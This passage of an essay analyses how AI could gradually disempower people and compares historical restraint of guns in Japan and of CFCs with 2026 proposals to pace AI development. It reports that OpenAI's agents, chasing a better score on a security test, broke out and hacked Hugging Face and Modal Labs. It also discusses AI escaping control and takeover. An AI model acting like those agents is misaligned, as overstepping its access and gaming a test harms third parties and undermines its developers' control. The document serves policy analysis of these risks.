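That is a remarkable change in who writes the code, but it is weaker evidence of a change in who is in charge, since an architect who lays no bricks still decides what the building looks like. Control would pass to the AI if the engineers could no longer tell good work from bad, which Estep thinks is likely once the AI becomes much more capable than they are. Guarding something, as banks guard gold, does not give it a will of its own either. Estep's argument also depends on AI picking up these habits from the people it works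 with, a thesis he offers without measurements.

As a remedy, he wants people to merge with AI, and he suggests combining the major AI systems into one so that it would have no rivals to fight. This would remove the competition that drives Critch's story, but also any second system that people could turn to if the first one went wrong.

Estep's account still fills a gap in Hendrycks's argument, which depends on AI becoming selfish. Critics replied that breeders would prevent this. But if companies already compete to protect and enlarge their AI systems, those systems can spread as fast as selfish ones would while remaining tame.

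### Influence, income and subsistence

Kulveit and colleagues separate two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a dwindling part of what goes on. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs. Income can fall somewhere between the two, and each outcome needs more to go wrong than the one before:

| Outcome | What has to happen |
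|---|---|
| Most people have less influence | Institutions stop needing their work and taxes, and votes or property don't make up for it |
| Most people have less income | AI replaces their wages, they own little, and governments redistribute little |
| Many people can't subsist | They also lose access to land, energy and food, and nobody with power protects them |

When firms and governments no longer need people's work, people lose some influence almost directly, because they can't threaten to strike if nobody employs them. Voting could make up for that loss, and it has worked well in Norway through a smaller change. People's incomes need not fall, however. If a country produced ten times as much and gave its people a fifth of it, their income would be twice the old economy's entire output, though they would have far less influence.

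Loss of subsistence requires the most conditions. If people could live decently on half of what the world produces today, then in an economy a thousand times larger they would need one part in two thousand of its output. Even a slightly generous elite could spare that. But farmland would not grow with the economy, and machines might outbid people for it, as in Epoch AI's long-run case. Food could then become very expensive while almost everything else became cheap. People would starve only if they had no claim on the land that anyone would enforce, and no one with such a claim chose to feed them.

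None of these losses has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on machines alone does not qualify, since people who rely on a power grid can still vote to rebuild it.

Firms and governments that rely on AI still need people who can do the work without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites doctors who used AI for twelve weeks to help them find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When they had to work without it again, their detection rate was 21% lower. The paper's model, in which people learn by practice and forget through disuse, predicts that people keep most of their skill until AI ability passes a sharp threshold, above which they lose it and can't easily recover it. The model also suggests that having people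 do a fifth of their tasks without AI would be a fairly cheap remedy. But a hospital that competes on cost would have to pay for that practice, while a rival that skipped it would look more efficient until its AI failed.

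## Attempts to stop a competitive technology: guns, ozone-destroying chemicals and AI

If every hospital had to keep its doctors' skills in practice, no hospital could gain by neglecting them. Step 5 of the argument for displacement is in effect that nobody can enforce such rules when breaking them brings an advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) how far such rules would have to reach.

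### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom argues that evolution, though it produced us, may not go on producing things worth having. He describes two ways it could fail, both in a future where minds can run as software and copy themselves. In the first, people hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until nobody conscious is left to benefit from a highly advanced economy, much as George Eliot had imagined. In the second, minds remain conscious but give up humour, love, games and art, because minds that only work leave more copies.

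Even if play and art evolved because they were useful, they may not stay useful. Bostrom suggests that some of them spread as displays. A person who can spare time for dancing or joking shows health and wit that are hard to fake. If future minds found more efficient ways to prove their quality, these displays would lose their advantage.

He proposes changing what competition rewards, for instance through taxes and subsidies. Suppose minds that spend some of their time on enjoyment grow 4% a year and minds that only work grow 5%. A tax that lowers the second group's growth by one percentage point removes the difference. But if some minds that only work, with 1% of the economy between them, escape the tax, they keep growing at 5% while everyone else grows at 4%. After about 480 years they have half of the economy.

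Bostrom concludes that if competition favours joyless minds, only coordination that covers everybody can reliably prevent them from taking over. He calls a world with a single decision-making power at the highest level a singleton. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or even a shared moral code with effective enforcement. It could leave most decisions to others, provided it could set the terms on which they compete.

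The main objection is that a power nobody can escape is itself dangerous. Bostrom concedes in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world tyranny would probably last longer than earlier ones, because its citizens would have no better-off neighbours to compare themselves with, as Soviet citizens had in the West. He guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5% chance of arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand.

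I don't think either argument refutes the other, since one concerns what unchecked competition does and the other what unchecked rulers do.

 

But the 480 years in the arithmetic above are long enough to allow a partial solution. Bostrom needs complete coverage because he is asking what would survive indefinitely. Governments that want to hold back one technology for a few decades can tolerate some cheating if the cheats gain only a little. History can help to show whether governments can do this without a world government.

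### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan supposedly gave up firearms, much as the fictional Erewhon destroyed its machines. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought the first matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths copied and improved them. In Perrin's account, 3,000 gunners broke the charges of a famous cavalry army at the battle of Nagashino in 1575. By the end of the century, he writes, Japan probably had more guns than any other country.

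The Tokugawa family won control of Japan in 1600 and kept it until 1868. From 1607, according to Perrin, they gathered gunmaking in one town, Nagahama, and made smiths get permission from a government commissioner for each order. The government then ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin says the warriors accepted this for several reasons, including that they made up perhaps 7 to 10% of the population and that guns let a farmer with little training kill a skilled swordsman. Swords also carried honour and people thought them beautiful, while guns were foreign. Perrin was writing during the nuclear arms race and wanted to show that a country could turn away from a weapon without falling into general decline.

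Historians have since corrected much of this. The Tokugawa regulated guns but never abolished them, and regional lords kept gunners and schools of gunnery in their domains. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how villagers used guns to drive boar and deer from their crops. In some domains villagers had more guns than the warriors did. The government ordered a national survey of guns in 1687, which suggests that they were still in use.

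Peace explains much of what remains of Perrin's story. The last great siege of the wars between the lords ended in 1615, and after the government crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major battle for more than two centuries. Its armies therefore needed few new guns. Warriors hardly used their swords in battle either, so disuse doesn't by itself show that Japan gave up the gun.

Gun development in Japan did slow down, though. Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, when European armies had used flintlocks for more than a hundred years. Within Japan, the Tokugawa were close to being a singleton. They ruled over about 260 lords, limited the number of castles, and made the lords leave their families in the capital as hostages. This made it hard for any lord to start an arms race, so the lords didn't have to fear losing one.

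This restraint worked only because no foreign army came. In the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, and the sea and distance helped keep foreign armies away. When American warships arrived in 1853, having only outdated guns put the whole country in danger. The government and the larger domains bought modern rifles and cannon, and armies equipped with them fought the civil war that followed the fall of the Tokugawa in 1868. More than two centuries of restraint ended within about fifteen years, once outsiders could take advantage of it.

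### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The case of ozone is harder for believers in step 5 to explain away, because nearly two hundred separate countries gave up a profitable technology with no world government to make them. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability was a problem. CFCs drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine:

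Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The world made more than a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066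 over Antarctica, according to the scientific assessment that the World Meteorological Organization and the UN published in 2022.

Substitutes made this affordable. Spray cans could use other gases, and chemical companies developed related compounds for refrigerators that did less damage to ozone or none. The expectation of rules helped to produce these substitutes, which then made stricter rules possible. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. In March 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining, the company promised to stop making CFCs. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those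 too.

The United States had little reason to wait for other countries before cutting its use of ozone-destroying chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. A large country could therefore expect to gain by acting first, whereas each owner in the example of the two mills lost by giving up the engine alone.

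Smaller and poorer countries gained less, and any of them might have profited by making CFCs for everyone else. The treaty therefore banned trade in CFCs, and in products such as refrigerators that contained them, with countries that stayed outside. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that these penalties changed the choice that governments faced. Suppose staying outside saves a country $10 million a year but costs it $200,000 in lost trade for every country that has joined. The country still gains by staying outside when the treaty has 20 members, but it loses money once there are more than 50, and each new member increases the loss for countries still outside.

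Money helped as well. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that paid for new equipment. China and India joined only after other countries had agreed to set it up.

Governments must report how much of these chemicals their countries make, import and export each year, and scientists can check the total by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the rise to eastern China, mainly two provinces. Investigators found foam factories there using the banned gas. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back sharply. The cheating went on for several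 years, but scientists could detect it without permission to enter a factory.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out and hacked Hugging Face. The agents, which were trying to get a better score on a security test, had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its models after the breach. Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

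A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as a plan for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The letter also implies that the people closest to the technology don't think the tools for slowing it exist yet.

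In September Amodei went further, proposing that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with the industry to control the pace, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on exports to China. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on speed. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release.

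Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he expects great benefits from AI. He also thinks that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Skilled workers would then be selecting for caution through the job market. This probably works best for practices that cost little. For the rest, Amodei wants compulsion, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

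His rivals have taken similar positions. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global agreement that people must always control AI.

The companies' actual agreement is much weaker. On 29 September six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". The document mentions future laws only vaguely.

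In December the companies added dates to their promises. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The companies are to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board meeting to review compliance by the same date. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

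Binding rules have met strong resistance in Washington. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act in September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's second set of proposals was poorly received outside his company. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build their own small models can't.

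Sacks has a point about costs, since a $5 million audit is trivial for a company with revenue of $10 billion and ruinous for one with revenue of $5 million. Hardin also observed that businesspeople escape competition partly by getting laws passed. But companies caught in a harmful race would ask for the same laws as companies that wanted to keep newcomers out, so we can't infer the motive from the request alone. A law could exempt small developers. That would answer Sacks's objection but leave a gap, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note.

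Some binding rules do exist. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws may make dangers easier to see, but reporting an incident does not in itself slow the work that led to it.

### The three cases compared

| | Guns in Japan | Ozone-destroying chemicals | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
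| Competitors | About 260 lords under one government, and no foreign attacker | Nearly 200 countries, but few large producers | A few leading companies, mostly American or Chinese, and many smaller ones |
| Cost of abstaining | Low during peace, very high after 1853 | Low, and lower still with aid and trade penalties | High for a company or country that slows down alone |
| Substitute | Older weapons were enough to keep order | Other chemicals did nearly the same job | None for the most capable AI, though slower development may keep many of the benefits |
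| Checking compliance | Fairly easy at the gunsmiths' workshops, harder in villages | Easy, through trade records and measurements of the air | Possible in part for large data centres, hard for what happens inside them |

The number of competitors matters less than one might expect. The ozone treaty had by far the most participants and is the clearest success. It succeeded because countries that gave up CFCs could still refrigerate food and lost no important advantage to countries that kept using them. Japan's lords, by contrast, were safe because the government kept their rivals as poorly armed as they were. In both cases, those who gave up the technology did not become vulnerable to others who kept it.

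AI companies don't have that protection. Suppose a company takes six months to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait could stretch this to about nine months, so the company would produce four models in three years while a rival that ignored the rule produced six. This is close to the worst case, because engineers could keep working with the older model while they waited. Still, if each model makes the next one much better, few companies would accept such a handicap alone. Anthropic did delay the start of training its next model by six weeks, as VandeHei and Allen report, which shows that a leading company can tolerate a short delay but is little evidence about a long one.

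The disadvantage of holding back can be reduced, however, as the ozone treaty's negotiators deliberately did. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips that few companies can make, so governments could in principle supply chips only to those who accept the rules. America already restricts China's access to such chips. But while any country could escape the ozone treaty's trade penalties by joining, America's export controls stay in place whatever China does. They may slow China down, but they give it no reason to hold back. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but commits neither to restraint.

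The lack of a substitute does not rule out an agreement either. The proposals of 2026 would replace fast progress with slower progress. Companies could still sell the AI they have, so customers would still get most of what they want now. If companies had to prove that their safeguards worked before going further, they would also have a reason to invest in better ones, as DuPont invested in new chemicals once it expected a ban. But DuPont's chemists knew roughly what they were looking for, whereas nobody yet knows how to prove that a system much cleverer than its makers will stay under their control.

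Checking compliance may be the condition that governments can do most about. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But an inspector outside the building can't tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and monitoring stations can't detect a copied model as they detect CFC-11. That is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. Some biologists want central control over AI reproduction, which would need inspectors with at least as much access in every country that had the chips.

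AI meets one condition fairly well, because it has few leading competitors, and work on verification has begun. But nothing protects competitors who slow down from those who don't. The ozone treaty shows that governments can build such protection without a singleton, though they had cheap alternatives to the harmful chemicals and a danger that satellites could photograph.

Even a successful agreement to slow AI development would do little by itself to keep people from becoming redundant. The proposals mostly address AI that escapes control or helps criminals, and employers could still replace their staff with approved models. But slower progress would give workers more time to retrain and voters more time to decide who should own the machines.
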